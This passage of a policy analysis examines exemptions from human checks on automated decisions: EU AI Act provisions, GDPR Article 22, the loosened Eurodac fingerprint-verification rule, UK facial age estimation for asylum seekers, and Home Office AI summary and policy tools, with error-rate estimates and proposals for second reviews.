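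Governments also narrowed other exemptions in the same negotiations. The Commission wanted to make it easier to refuse people's requests to see or delete their data. The February draft would allow refusal only when someone sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the governments also added safeguards to a new exemption for one-to-one biometric verification. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would have organisations choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods.

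National governments pressed for wide exemptions in the AI Act in 2022 but have now trimmed others. They may have become more cautious about exemptions, or they may be more willing to trim those that don't benefit them. The exemptions they have now trimmed would mostly benefit companies, while those in the AI Act benefit their own police and border agencies. Several governments have also changed since 2022, so the comparison proves neither explanation, but it is a reason not to expect the same restraint when parliaments decide how to use Article 14(5).

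Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened its rules. Article 22 of the British version used to allow solely automated decisions only under the same three exceptions as the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits them, provided that the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data, gives people information about the decision, and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

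Suppose a city council's software refuses a resident a reduction in her local tax. Under the old rule, the council would normally have needed a law authorising the automated decision. Under the new rule, it can send the refusal first and have an official look at the case if she objects. As with the IRS's automatic penalties, only people who respond to the letter get a human check.

The British reform keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. It also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This makes it harder to present a decision as human when someone merely approved the system's output without reviewing it. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations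 on what counts as meaningful involvement, and those regulations could set a demanding standard or a very low one.

### An exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It looks even easier to abuse than Article 14(5), because the company that wants to avoid the rules decides whether the exemption applies. However, the company cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

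Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify a system for the exemption. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. At most, that involvement can help show that the software performs only a minor task. The draft also describes human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, which would make little sense if oversight exempted them from the rules.

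The draft also covers providers who might divide one risky system into several that look harmless. Suppose one program extracts figures from a benefit claimant's payslips, another compares them with her application, and a third uses the differences to recommend whether to stop payment. The provider might call the first two preparatory. Under the draft, the three count as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision. The same rule applies to AI agents that work through linked steps. A procedural program stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of a case.

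If a provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses of a general-purpose product, those uses count as part of the product's intended purpose under the draft, even if the terms of service exclude them. A market surveillance authority can challenge the provider's assessment.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were still in draft when Legal 500 discussed them on 12 November 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. Providers lobbying for a wider exemption may still get some of the examples changed. But the draft shows that a regulator can narrow a clause before any case reaches court, when the clause contains conditions it can interpret.

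### What the narrowed clauses have in common

The table compares the main exemptions.

| Exemption | Who decides that it applies | Must they give reasons? | What replaces the check | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | The EU or a national legislature | No | Nothing in the article itself | The two-person rule starts in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The provider | Yes, in a documented assessment | Registration and possible inspection | The Commission's draft reads it narrowly |
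| GDPR, Article 22(2), decisions authorised by law | The EU or a national legislature | Not expressly | Safeguards laid down in the law | *SCHUFA* closed one way around the article |
| UK rules since the 2025 Act | The organisation | It must give information about the decision | Human intervention on request | Parliament widened permitted automation |
| US automatic penalties | The IRS, through its use of a program | No | Nothing, unless the taxpayer objects | The Tax Court extended the exemption |

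Five clauses chosen for their relevance cannot show how often exemptions narrow, but they do suggest why some do. Judges and regulators had room to narrow the exemptions in Article 22 and Article 6(3) because they could ask whether a safeguard was suitable or a task really preparatory. The American exemption depends on whether a computer calculated the penalty, so the quality of the decision no longer mattered once the Tax Court accepted that one had.

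The affected person's position also matters. The applicants in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* knew about the refusals, could identify the company responsible, and relied on their own rights in court. The Walquists also went to court, but they based their case on a theory about money and never seriously contested the exemption. An exemption can therefore widen partly because the first case to reach the judges doesn't seriously challenge it.

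Article 14(5) allows an exemption only where the second check would be disproportionate, and the Charter gives judges a reason to take that requirement seriously. Most of the article's other features make narrowing less likely. The legislature decides for itself whether the check is disproportionate, it need not give reasons or provide a substitute, and the people affected are among the least likely to find out. A court could still narrow a badly drafted exempting law, but it would probably need a well-documented case.

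A court ruling would take years. The GDPR had applied for five and a half years when the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA*, and the court ruled on the passenger records directive about four years after the deadline for putting it into national law. At the same pace, a ruling on an exemption from the two-person rule would arrive between late 2031 and the middle of 2033. A parliament could avoid most of that wait by limiting its law to urgent cases, requiring a second person to check each match the next day, and setting a date on which the exemption expires unless the police can show what the missing check would have caught.

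## Fingerprint matches, face matches and age estimates in asylum

In May 2024, a month before it adopted the AI Act, the EU loosened a rule in its asylum law that an expert must check every fingerprint match from the asylum database Eurodac. The new law requires this check only "where necessary". This is in effect an open-ended exemption, and it is already in use, unlike the one in Article 14(5) of the AI Act.

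### What a Eurodac match decides

Eurodac began operating in 2003. *Focus on Eurodac* (Vavoula, 2023) explains that the EU designed it to support the Dublin system, the rules on which member state has to examine an asylum claim. For example, Italian officials might fingerprint a woman after she crosses the border, and she might apply for asylum in Germany two months later. When German officials scan her fingers, Eurodac returns the Italian record, and Germany can start a procedure to send her to Italy. If a match is false, the applicant may face transfer to a country they have never entered. New rules on responsibility have since replaced the Dublin system but keep its basic logic.

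A Eurodac match now affects more than which country handles a claim. According to Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, the 2024 reform added facial images, scans of identity documents, and records on people staying irregularly or brought ashore by rescuers. The minimum age for taking biometric data fell from 14 to six, although Jacob doubts that data from young children are reliable, because their faces and fingerprints change as they grow. Eurodac compares each new entry with every category of record and links entries that seem to belong to the same person. Officials can then see whether another state has rejected that person's claim, and may treat several entries as a sign that the person will abscond before deportation.

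The new Eurodac started in June 2026, on the same day as the EU's wider migration reform. According to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*, a technical fault disrupted it in several member states on the first day.

### From "shall" to "where necessary"

Article 25(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) required a fingerprint expert in the state that received a result to check it immediately. The expert needed specific training in this type of comparison. If the match was false, the state had to erase the result and report the error within three working days.

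Article 38 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the training and the reporting deadline, but makes the check depend on the kind of match.

| Match | Check under the 2013 law | Check under the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints only | An expert must check | An expert must check "where necessary" |
| Fingerprints and face | Eurodac held no faces | Fingerprints "where necessary"; the state "may" check the face |
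| Face only | Eurodac held no faces | An expert must check and verify |

The strict rule for faces in Article 38(5) makes sense. Officials are supposed to search by face alone only when they cannot take usable fingerprints, for instance because of damaged fingertips, and they must first try every way of obtaining prints. But only one expert is needed, and that expert's training depends on "national practice". Specialist examiners did much better than ordinary staff in the passport experiments, so the quality of the check depends heavily on whom a country counts as an expert.

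The looser rule for a double match is also defensible. If software wrongly matches two strangers' fingerprints, it is unlikely to wrongly match their faces too, so a match on both is strong evidence. This reasoning does not support applying the "where necessary" rule to a match on fingerprints alone, since there is no second comparison.

Article 38 does not specify who decides when a check is necessary, or on what grounds. Presumably the receiving state decides, since its expert would do the check. It could do so through a ministry's written policy or leave the decision to a busy official. The disproportionality exemption in the AI Act at least requires a law. Under Article 38, a state could apparently stop most fingerprint checks by internal instruction, and applicants would have no published rule to challenge.

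The member state of origin, which supplied the data, remains responsible for "final identification", in cooperation with the other states concerned. Article 38 does not require an expert for this step either, so officials could complete it by exchanging files without anyone comparing the prints.

The same regulation contains a much more careful exemption. Police may search Eurodac only in connection with terrorism or other serious crime, and a separate authority must first confirm that the request meets the legal conditions. In exceptionally urgent cases, Article 32(4) lets that authority forward the request at once and check afterwards whether it met the conditions and whether the case was urgent. If the access was unjustified, everyone who received the information must erase it. The lawmakers could have limited "where necessary" in a similar way, for example by requiring a check whenever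 a match would lead to a transfer.

### How the words entered the law

In November 2016, Germany and France preferred automatic comparison of fingerprints to verification by experts, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Commission opposed the change, and the country chairing the talks kept the compulsory check. The documents from the negotiations do not explain why Germany and France wanted less checking.

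The words "where necessary" appear in the governments' position in a later drafting table from the Council of the EU. The governments probably added them in June 2017, when they extended their negotiating mandate. The next extension, in February 2018, concerned resettlement (Council of the EU, 2018).

The European Parliament had wanted an expert to check both fingerprints and faces, without exception, when officials searched with both. The final compromise followed the governments' position on fingerprints, but it requires an expert to check every face-only match. This is stricter than what either side had proposed. The governments had asked for a check without specifying an expert, and Parliament had wanted an expert only "where necessary".

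Negotiators reached a provisional deal in mid-2018, which Vavoula describes as secret. The wider asylum reform then stalled because Parliament wanted to pass all its parts together. The Commission built on the deal when it revived the proposal in 2020. Parltrack's *Activities of Malin Björk related to 2016/0132(COD)*, a record of one MEP's amendments, suggests that she tried to delete "if necessary" from the rule on expert checks of linked Eurodac records. The words remained in Article 38.

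None of these documents explains the change. The most likely reason is that it gave Germany and France most of what they had wanted while keeping a reference to an expert in the text. The two countries could have made a reasonable case for the change. Officials take prints from all of an applicant's fingers, so false matches are probably rare, and trained examiners are expensive.

The work involved in checking every match is easy to overestimate, however. If Eurodac returned 500,000 fingerprint matches a year and an expert needed three minutes for each, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time experts across the EU. If one match in 10,000 were false, the checks would protect up to 50 people. Some governments might consider 500 hours per person excessive, while others might compare it with the cost of transferring someone to the wrong country and defending the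 decision in court.

The change also makes the error rate harder to measure. States must still report false matches to eu-LISA, the agency that runs Eurodac, but they can report only those somebody notices. If experts check fewer matches, reported errors will fall even if the software has not improved. A government could then cite the lower number as proof that checks are unnecessary. Sending a random sample of matches to an expert would prevent this.

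### Whether the two-person rule reaches Eurodac

The AI Act does not fill the gap for ordinary applicants. Its two-person rule covers only identification without a person's active involvement. An applicant who places her fingers on a scanner seems to be actively involved, like the suspect photographed in custody in the Commission's draft guidelines.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of recital 17 partly supports the narrow reading, because it describes remote systems as typically observing several people at once, which a fingerprint scanner does not do. A court would have to stretch the definition of a remote system to bring routine Eurodac registration within the rule. One may still object that involvement under compulsion is not much of a safeguard.

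Police searches are different because the suspect takes no part when investigators search Eurodac with a fingerprint from a crime scene or a face from a security camera. If the matching software counts as AI, the two-person rule should apply to these searches unless a law lifts it. Article 38 of the Eurodac regulation requires one expert to check a face in such a search, but it does not describe a second check as disproportionate, so it is a weak basis for claiming the exemption.

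The word "asylum" in Article 14(5) therefore matters little for the EU's main asylum database. If the database's matching software counts as AI, the general oversight duty probably covers it, because Annex III separately lists systems that identify people in migration and asylum work. That duty does not require anyone to examine a particular match.

Even these obligations are years away. Eurodac's new face recognition, in use since June 2026, should qualify for the 2030 deadline that the Commission's draft guidelines set for the EU's large databases. The draft predates the July 2026 amendment that postponed other deadlines, so the Commission will need to confirm the date in the final guidelines.

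Until then, an applicant's best argument may come from data protection law. If an official orders a transfer because of a match that nobody checked, the applicant's lawyer could cite *SCHUFA* and argue that the match effectively decided the case. The government would answer that officials also consider her family ties and other grounds of responsibility. She may win if the official simply accepted the match, but she would first have to find out that nobody had checked it.

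### Estimating age from a face in Britain

Jacob notes that Eurodac does not store the results of age assessments, so it will not help an official who doubts that an applicant is a child. Britain plans to use facial age estimation for such cases. A model trained on faces of known ages estimates the applicant's age from a photograph, without searching a database for a matching person. The AI Act's two-person rule would not cover this, even in the EU, because the tool does not identify anyone.

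A child whom officials mistake for an adult can lose protection and end up living among adults, and an adult they mistake for a child may endanger the children around him. At Dover, officers now rely on documents, appearance and interviews. Social workers carry out fuller assessments for a local authority or the Home Office's National Age Assessment Board, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*.

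Officials often misjudge age under the existing system. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that officials handled 6,400 age cases in the year to March 2026 and initially assessed 43% as adults. Of the people they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The true share may be higher, since a child whom nobody reassesses remains recorded as an adult.

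In a 2025 statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister envisaged full use of the technology during 2026. The plan has since been delayed. Solmaz (2026) reports that the Home Office awarded Akhter Computers a £322,000 contract, with a trial on live cases in Dover and a wider rollout planned for 2027. The software comes from the German company Cognitec.

### What an error of 2.5 years means

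POST, citing Home Office guidance, puts the mean absolute error of the best facial age estimation systems at about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18, with larger errors for female faces. This is the average gap between estimated and actual age in either direction, so individual estimates can miss by much more.

If the software's errors follow a bell curve centred on a person's real age, a mean absolute error of 2.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years (2.5 divided by 0.8). The software would then estimate that a boy aged 17 and a half was 18 or older 44% of the time. About one estimate in twenty would be wrong by more than six years.

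The estimates are probably not centred on the real age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on seven algorithms. The best of them estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. If estimates of the boy's age averaged 18 and a half, with the same mean error, the software would classify him as an adult about 57% of the time.

Providers can reduce this risk by setting a "challenge age" above 18 and treating anyone whose estimate falls below it as a possible child. The table applies the centred bell curve to three thresholds. Its third column uses the mean error of 4.6 years that the Home Office found for girls under 18 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

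| Threshold | Boy of 17½, mean error 2.5 years: called an adult | Girl of 17½, mean error 4.6 years: called an adult | Man of 22, mean error 2.5 years: called a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44% | 47% | 10% |
| 21 | 13% | 27% | 37% |
| 25 | 1% | 10% | 83% |

A high threshold protects both children, but the girl's risk is still more than ten times the boy's, because only a large error can put either of them above the threshold and large errors are more common for her. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern when it analysed tests of Cognitec's software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a threshold of 18, a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classified as an adult, and at a threshold of 24, more than ten times as likely.

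Age estimates also depend on the quality of the photograph. Cognitec's software put more than two thirds of 16-year-olds at 18 or over in NIST's photographs from border posts, and more than a third in better photographs from immigration offices. The Dover photographs may resemble those from border posts, since the Home Office found that pictures taken at the first encounter were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. It tested only about 500 people with such pictures, among 2.5 million images that came mostly from visas and residence permits. It also suspected that trauma and hard journeys make people look older, but could not separate this effect from that of poor image quality.

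These results do not show how well the Home Office's final tool will perform. The leaked report does not name its best supplier, so its figures may not describe Cognitec. NIST publishes detailed results only for ages 16 and 25. Cognitec replied that its bias was low compared with other algorithms of similar accuracy. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because the largest group in age disputes in 2025 came from Sub-Saharan Africa.

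### The officer's role and the objections

The Home Office describes the software as an "assistive tool" that will not replace or overrule human judgement. The department promises to treat people whose age is uncertain as children until a further assessment. In Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data*, the department argues that more information will help vulnerable children by letting officials decide with greater confidence.

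Human Rights Watch objected in 2025 that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings. The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the reports on its tests and trial. This partly answers the objection, but a review of the Home Office's reports is less independent than a test the laboratory designs itself.

The British Association of Social Workers predicts "major safeguarding mistakes" and considers social workers' method the best way to assess age. Social workers have an interest in that conclusion, and the available figures do not show how often they are wrong. But they can spend time with a young person and ask about school, family and the journey, and so gather evidence that a photograph cannot provide.

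The Home Office's strongest argument is that officers already misjudge age, so even an imperfect estimate could improve their decisions. This is true only if the software and the officers make different mistakes. If both overestimate the age of an exhausted teenager, the estimate will only make a wrong decision look better supported.

Greater confidence is therefore a risk as well as a benefit. An officer who thinks a boy could be 17 would currently give him the benefit of the doubt. If the software estimates that he is 21, she may not feel any doubt, and the promise to treat uncertain cases as children would no longer protect him. The Home Office could reduce this risk by having officers record their own judgement before they see the estimate, and by allowing the estimate to trigger a further assessment but never to prevent one. More adults would then temporarily enter the children's system,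 which is the problem ministers want the software to solve.

### What a second officer could correct

A second officer is most useful when she has the evidence needed to reach the right answer, as when a second fingerprint expert compares the same two sets of prints as the first. But if the prints match a record that contains the wrong details, neither expert can correct it. Suppose a clerk in a crowded reception centre saves one woman's fingerprints and photograph under another woman's details. When the first woman's fingerprints and face are checked months later, both match the record, and any expert would rightly confirm the matches. Only the state that entered the data may amend it, so an official elsewhere who discovers the mix-up must inform that state and wait. Asking the applicant where she has been and comparing her answer with the record would do more to reveal the error than checking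 her fingerprints again.

A second officer reviewing a decision about age could notice a badly lit photograph, an overlooked birth certificate or a date that an interpreter got wrong. She could also ask for a fuller assessment when her colleague is too sure of himself. But she cannot tell from a boy's face whether he turned 18 last month or will turn 18 next spring. Two officers who see the same tired face and the same estimate will tend to make the same mistake, and neither will learn from one case that the software overestimates the age of girls from Sub-Saharan Africa. The Home Office could find that out by comparing each group's estimates with the results of later assessments.

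## AI tools used in deciding asylum claims

Since July 2025, asylum caseworkers at the British Home Office have had a chat tool that answers questions about policy on the applicant's country. Since April 2026, every caseworker has also had a tool that summarises the applicant's interview. Caseworkers still make the decision themselves and are supposed to read all the evidence first. How well they check the software depends on how much of the interview they read once they have the summary.

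Both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It spent six months collecting information, with the help of two MPs, through parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The error rates it obtained are for GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better.

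### One claim, from interview to decision

Suppose a man tells his interviewer that police in his country held him for two days over political leaflets. Halfway through the interview, he mentions that officers looked for him at his mother's house after he fled.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, explains the two-stage test that a caseworker has to apply to his claim. She first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether he has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could cause him to fear persecution, and whether he does fear it. She then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would be persecuted if he returned. The visit to his mother matters for the second stage because it suggests that the police are still interested in him. If the summary omits the visit and the caseworker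 overlooks it in the transcript, she may conclude that they are not.

| Stage | Who reads the transcript | Who reads AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the main interview | There is none yet | The interviewer may ask the policy tool about the country |
| After the interview | The man and his lawyer, who may correct it | Neither of them |
| Decision | The caseworker, who must read all the evidence | The caseworker, who has the summary and the policy tool |
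| Quality check, on about 2% of decisions | Presumably a specialist, who checks whether the caseworker considered every document | The check does not cover the summary |
| Appeal after a refusal | The judge and both sides | The man still has no copy of the summary |

The caseworker may have interviewed the man herself. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that 73% of the decision-makers who answered a 2025 staff survey said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person apparently interviews the claimant and decides the claim. A caseworker who did the interview may remember the police visit and need the summary only to refresh her memory. For a colleague who takes over the file, the summary may be the first account of the claim she reads.

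Language models can easily lose a remark like the man's. The lawyers cite research in which models neglected the middle of long texts and had trouble with implied meaning. The man may never say that the police still want him, because he thinks the visit makes it obvious.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the AI summaries in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. Both trials were in the same two offices, which the department chose because they were available. Staff recorded their own work on 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

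Caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that they took about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), Sam Illingworth points out that the time saved would otherwise have been spent reading the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

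That is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. Transcripts can run to 50 pages, and 49 minutes is enough to read that many at about a page a minute. Users described the summary as a refresher, so some may have read the transcript only once instead of going back to it as they used to. The Home Office could test this by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long.

Reviewers also examined a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, so the department concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed decisions. The evaluation describes this as a review of decision quality, so the lawyers seem to underrate it when they treat it as only a comparison of outcomes. But the evaluation does not give the sample size. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases and upheld half of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups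 would have been about 11 percentage points either way.

The pilot also left out the cases that matter most for human verification, those with faulty summaries. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, as the asylum minister of the time confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). The pilot therefore did not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults, or what they would have decided if they hadn't.

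The evidence on users' confidence in the summaries comes from very few people. After the first trial, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second trial, and the Home Office left their answers out.

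Some users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubts a sentence in a summary may therefore have to search the whole transcript for its source.

### What counts as a failed summary

After the rollout, the Home Office stopped screening every summary. Between April and July 2026, its specialists checked 203 of them. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Failed and flagged summaries went to a second review, in which 30 of the 56 summaries reviewed failed.

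According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group calculates that 15% of the sample failed the second review, and contrasts both rates with the pilot's 9%. The two checks applied different standards, so the comparison is only limited evidence that the summaries got worse after the pilot.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
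|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or incomplete | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| An omitted fact | Could be enough for removal | Lowers the relevance score, which cannot fail a summary |
| Result | 9% removed | 22% failed the first review, 15% the second |

The definition of a failure comes from a September 2026 freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes. He explains that specialists score each summary on five criteria but can fail it only on usefulness or factual consistency. One of the other three is relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts. A summary that left out the visit to the mother's house could therefore pass if everything in it were true and the specialist still found it useful. But a specialist can now fail an accurate summary for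 being unhelpful, which does not appear to have been a reason for removal in the pilot. The true rate of harmful summaries could be higher or lower than either figure.

The totals also leave 19 of the 203 summaries without a reported result. If these were the flagged ones, 64 summaries should have gone to second review, and eight were still waiting. The final failure rate would then be between 15% and 19%.

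The Home Office has not published how the specialists chose the 203 summaries, so it is unclear how far these rates apply to others. If they chose at random, the 95% confidence interval is 17% to 28% for the first-review failure rate and 11% to 20% for the 15% figure. If they chose mainly summaries of long or difficult interviews, the rate in ordinary cases could be lower.

Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is uncertain because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the calculation divides the 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases handled in four months. A random sample of 203 would give a fairly good estimate of the error rate even if the total were 70,000. But checking so few means that almost every faulty summary now reaches a caseworker without a specialist check, whereas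 in the pilot caseworkers did not receive the summaries that specialists had identified as faulty.

According to Illingworth, the inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received only seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries. Busy staff often don't report errors they notice, so caseworkers may have caught more than seven, but the gap is large enough to give the department reason to check whether they are noticing the faults.

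### A policy tool with no measured error rate

The second tool searches the Home Office's notes on countries of origin and writes an answer to the caseworker's question. For the man in our example, a caseworker might ask how the police in his country treat people who distribute opposition leaflets.

The Home Office tested this tool in two other offices from October to December 2024, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it. Users reported saving an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 preparing for the interview and 25 writing the decision. They said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In a survey of 39 users, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and two people (5%) were not.

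None of this measures accuracy. A caseworker who has not read the note cannot know whether the answer is right, and the evaluation reports no test in which experts compared answers with the notes. Open Rights Group also objects that the tool interprets text instead of just retrieving it, and so helps shape the information caseworkers use to make decisions.

An error in the policy tool can affect more people than an error in an interview summary, such as an omitted police visit, which harms only one applicant. If the tool leaves out a recent crackdown, caseworkers in several offices may repeat the mistake for every applicant from that country who distributed leaflets. Such errors would be fairly easy to test for, because the policy notes contain the right answers. Country experts could write a set of questions for each note and rerun them whenever the note or the model changes.

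In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that experts and the department's country policy team were still testing the tool. Electronic Immigration Network reported that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped.

The savings recorded in a pilot have not yet produced visibly faster asylum decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculates that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions, because staff numbers and the mix of cases could also have changed.

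### Whether caseworkers still decide

The Home Office's main defence is that trained people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. He added that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The department regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report from October 2026.

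Martha Dark, founder of the campaign group Foxglove, says in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that a person can still go wrong by relying on inaccurate information in an AI summary. The legal opinion written for Open Rights Group similarly argues that caseworkers must take everything material into account, and that a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits a material fact fails to do so, even if she thinks carefully about what she has read.

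The lawyers suspect that caseworkers do not read every source in full, because they cannot see how the tool would otherwise save time. The pilot's figures allow a more innocent explanation, as described above. But the lawyers are right that the department needs better evidence that caseworkers read everything than its own instruction to do so, because software can make a caseworker open a transcript but cannot make her read all of it.

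Several of the lawyers' other arguments concern what the Home Office did before the rollout. Public law requires a decision-maker to make reasonable enquiries, and the lawyers think the stakes in asylum raise that standard. They say the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not adequately assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias, and the alternatives. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test fully whether the summaries affected different groups of applicants differently. It says it completed equality assessments for both tools, but the lawyers found none published.

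The lawyers also assessed the department against the government's AI Playbook, guidance from February 2025 that calls for meaningful human control and for testing. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook was published, but both tools went into general use afterwards.

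The hardest objection to answer concerns secrecy. Turley wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used". The lawyers think fairness entitles applicants to know that officials use AI and how they use it, and to receive the summary. They consider the failure to inform applicants "likely to be unlawful". Most of their other conclusions depend on whether the tools prove inaccurate or caseworkers neglect the sources. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which does not bind a court. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the group says the opinion opens the way to legal challenges. To bring one, an applicant first has to suspect that a summary influenced the decision.

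The lawyers suggest that the department could have considered simpler tools. Instead of a summary, software could produce an index of the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture, for example. The caseworker would then go back to the applicant's own words and could easily detect invented facts. But as with a summary, the caseworker could not see that an entry was missing.

### The quality of the decisions and of the checks

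The chief inspector's report describes the conditions in which caseworkers use these tools. Inspectors did their fieldwork between June and December 2025, before the summaries went live, so the report's findings on quality are mostly about the caseworkers.

Home Office reviewers score sampled decisions from 1 to 5, and the department wants at least 75% to score 1 or 2. Tuckett found that 54% did in the year to October 2025. Another 40% were unsatisfactory, though reviewers thought the outcome was probably correct, and the remaining 6% were probably wrong or involved a serious failing in an area such as safeguarding. The department's own analysis put the share scoring 1 or 2 at 62%.

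A separate review by a central Home Office team had much worse results. In August and September 2025, the team sampled 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett cautions that this was one limited exercise. It may have examined an unusual group of cases, but the routine reviews may also be too lenient. When senior caseworkers checked assessments by the specialists who review decisions, they found only 38% satisfactory. Several offices did not carry out these checks.

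Inexperience is part of the problem. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. The department had hired more than 800 people in 2023 without testing them for the skills the work requires. Of the 252 who answered the survey, 84% thought managers put quantity before quality, and 44% had received no mentoring.

These findings can support the tools as well as count against them. A new caseworker who doesn't know where to look in a long country note may make a better decision with help. But she is also less likely to notice errors in that help, and a high target gives her a reason not to check. Of the survey respondents who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, about half found them accurate and relevant, while 15% disagreed. Only six respondents had used the interview summaries. Inspectors also found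 that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department does not permit Copilot for this work.

Tuckett's report makes no recommendation specifically about AI. His office, the ICIBI, lists 12 new inspections in its plan for 2026–27, and none is devoted to the two tools. One covers the department's review of refusals before an appeal, which is among the few points at which a second official looks at a case.

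That review covers only a limited number of appeals. According to Tuckett, 74% of the refusals that its staff withdrew in 2024 contained an error or were partly flawed. This figure excludes the refusals that the unit defended, so it is not the error rate for all refusals. Still, another official can find serious mistakes by going back over a file.

The routine quality review covers only a sample of cases. The department has reduced its target from 3.5% to 2% of decisions, though it now also samples 2% of interviews. Neither this review nor the pre-appeal review ensures that a second person checks every claim. Refusals are also more likely to be reviewed than grants, because a refused applicant can appeal, while an applicant who wrongly receives asylum has no reason to. The 37 doubtful grants were found only because someone inside the department chose to check.

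### When both officials read the same summary

The Home Office could require a second caseworker to approve each decision. The second caseworker might notice a contradiction within the summary, but this check would do little about omissions if both relied on the same summary. In the example, both would read about the leaflets and the two days in custody, and neither would know about the police visit. They could discuss the case carefully, agree that the police had lost interest, and refuse the claim.

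A second caseworker who read the transcript might notice the visit, especially if she wrote down the main facts before seeing the summary. The applicant might also notice that it was missing, since he knows what he told the interviewer. To compare these checks, suppose that 100 summaries each omit one important fact and that the first caseworker always relies on the summary. Suppose also that a careful reader of the transcript finds 80 of the missing facts, while 60 applicants respond when they receive their summary and 54 of them spot the omission.

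| Additional check (invented rates) | Omissions found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| A second official reads only the same summary | 0 |
| The applicant receives the summary and may correct it | 54 |
| A second official reads the transcript | 80 |
| Both the second official and the applicant check, with independent errors | 91 |

The pilot suggests that the time saved by using summaries could go toward second readings of some transcripts. If a summary saves 23 minutes per case and a full reading takes 72, the department could give about a third of transcripts a full second reading without spending more time on transcripts overall than it did before it introduced the tool. It could start with proposed refusals, where an overlooked fact can send someone back to danger, and add a random sample of other cases to measure the error rate.

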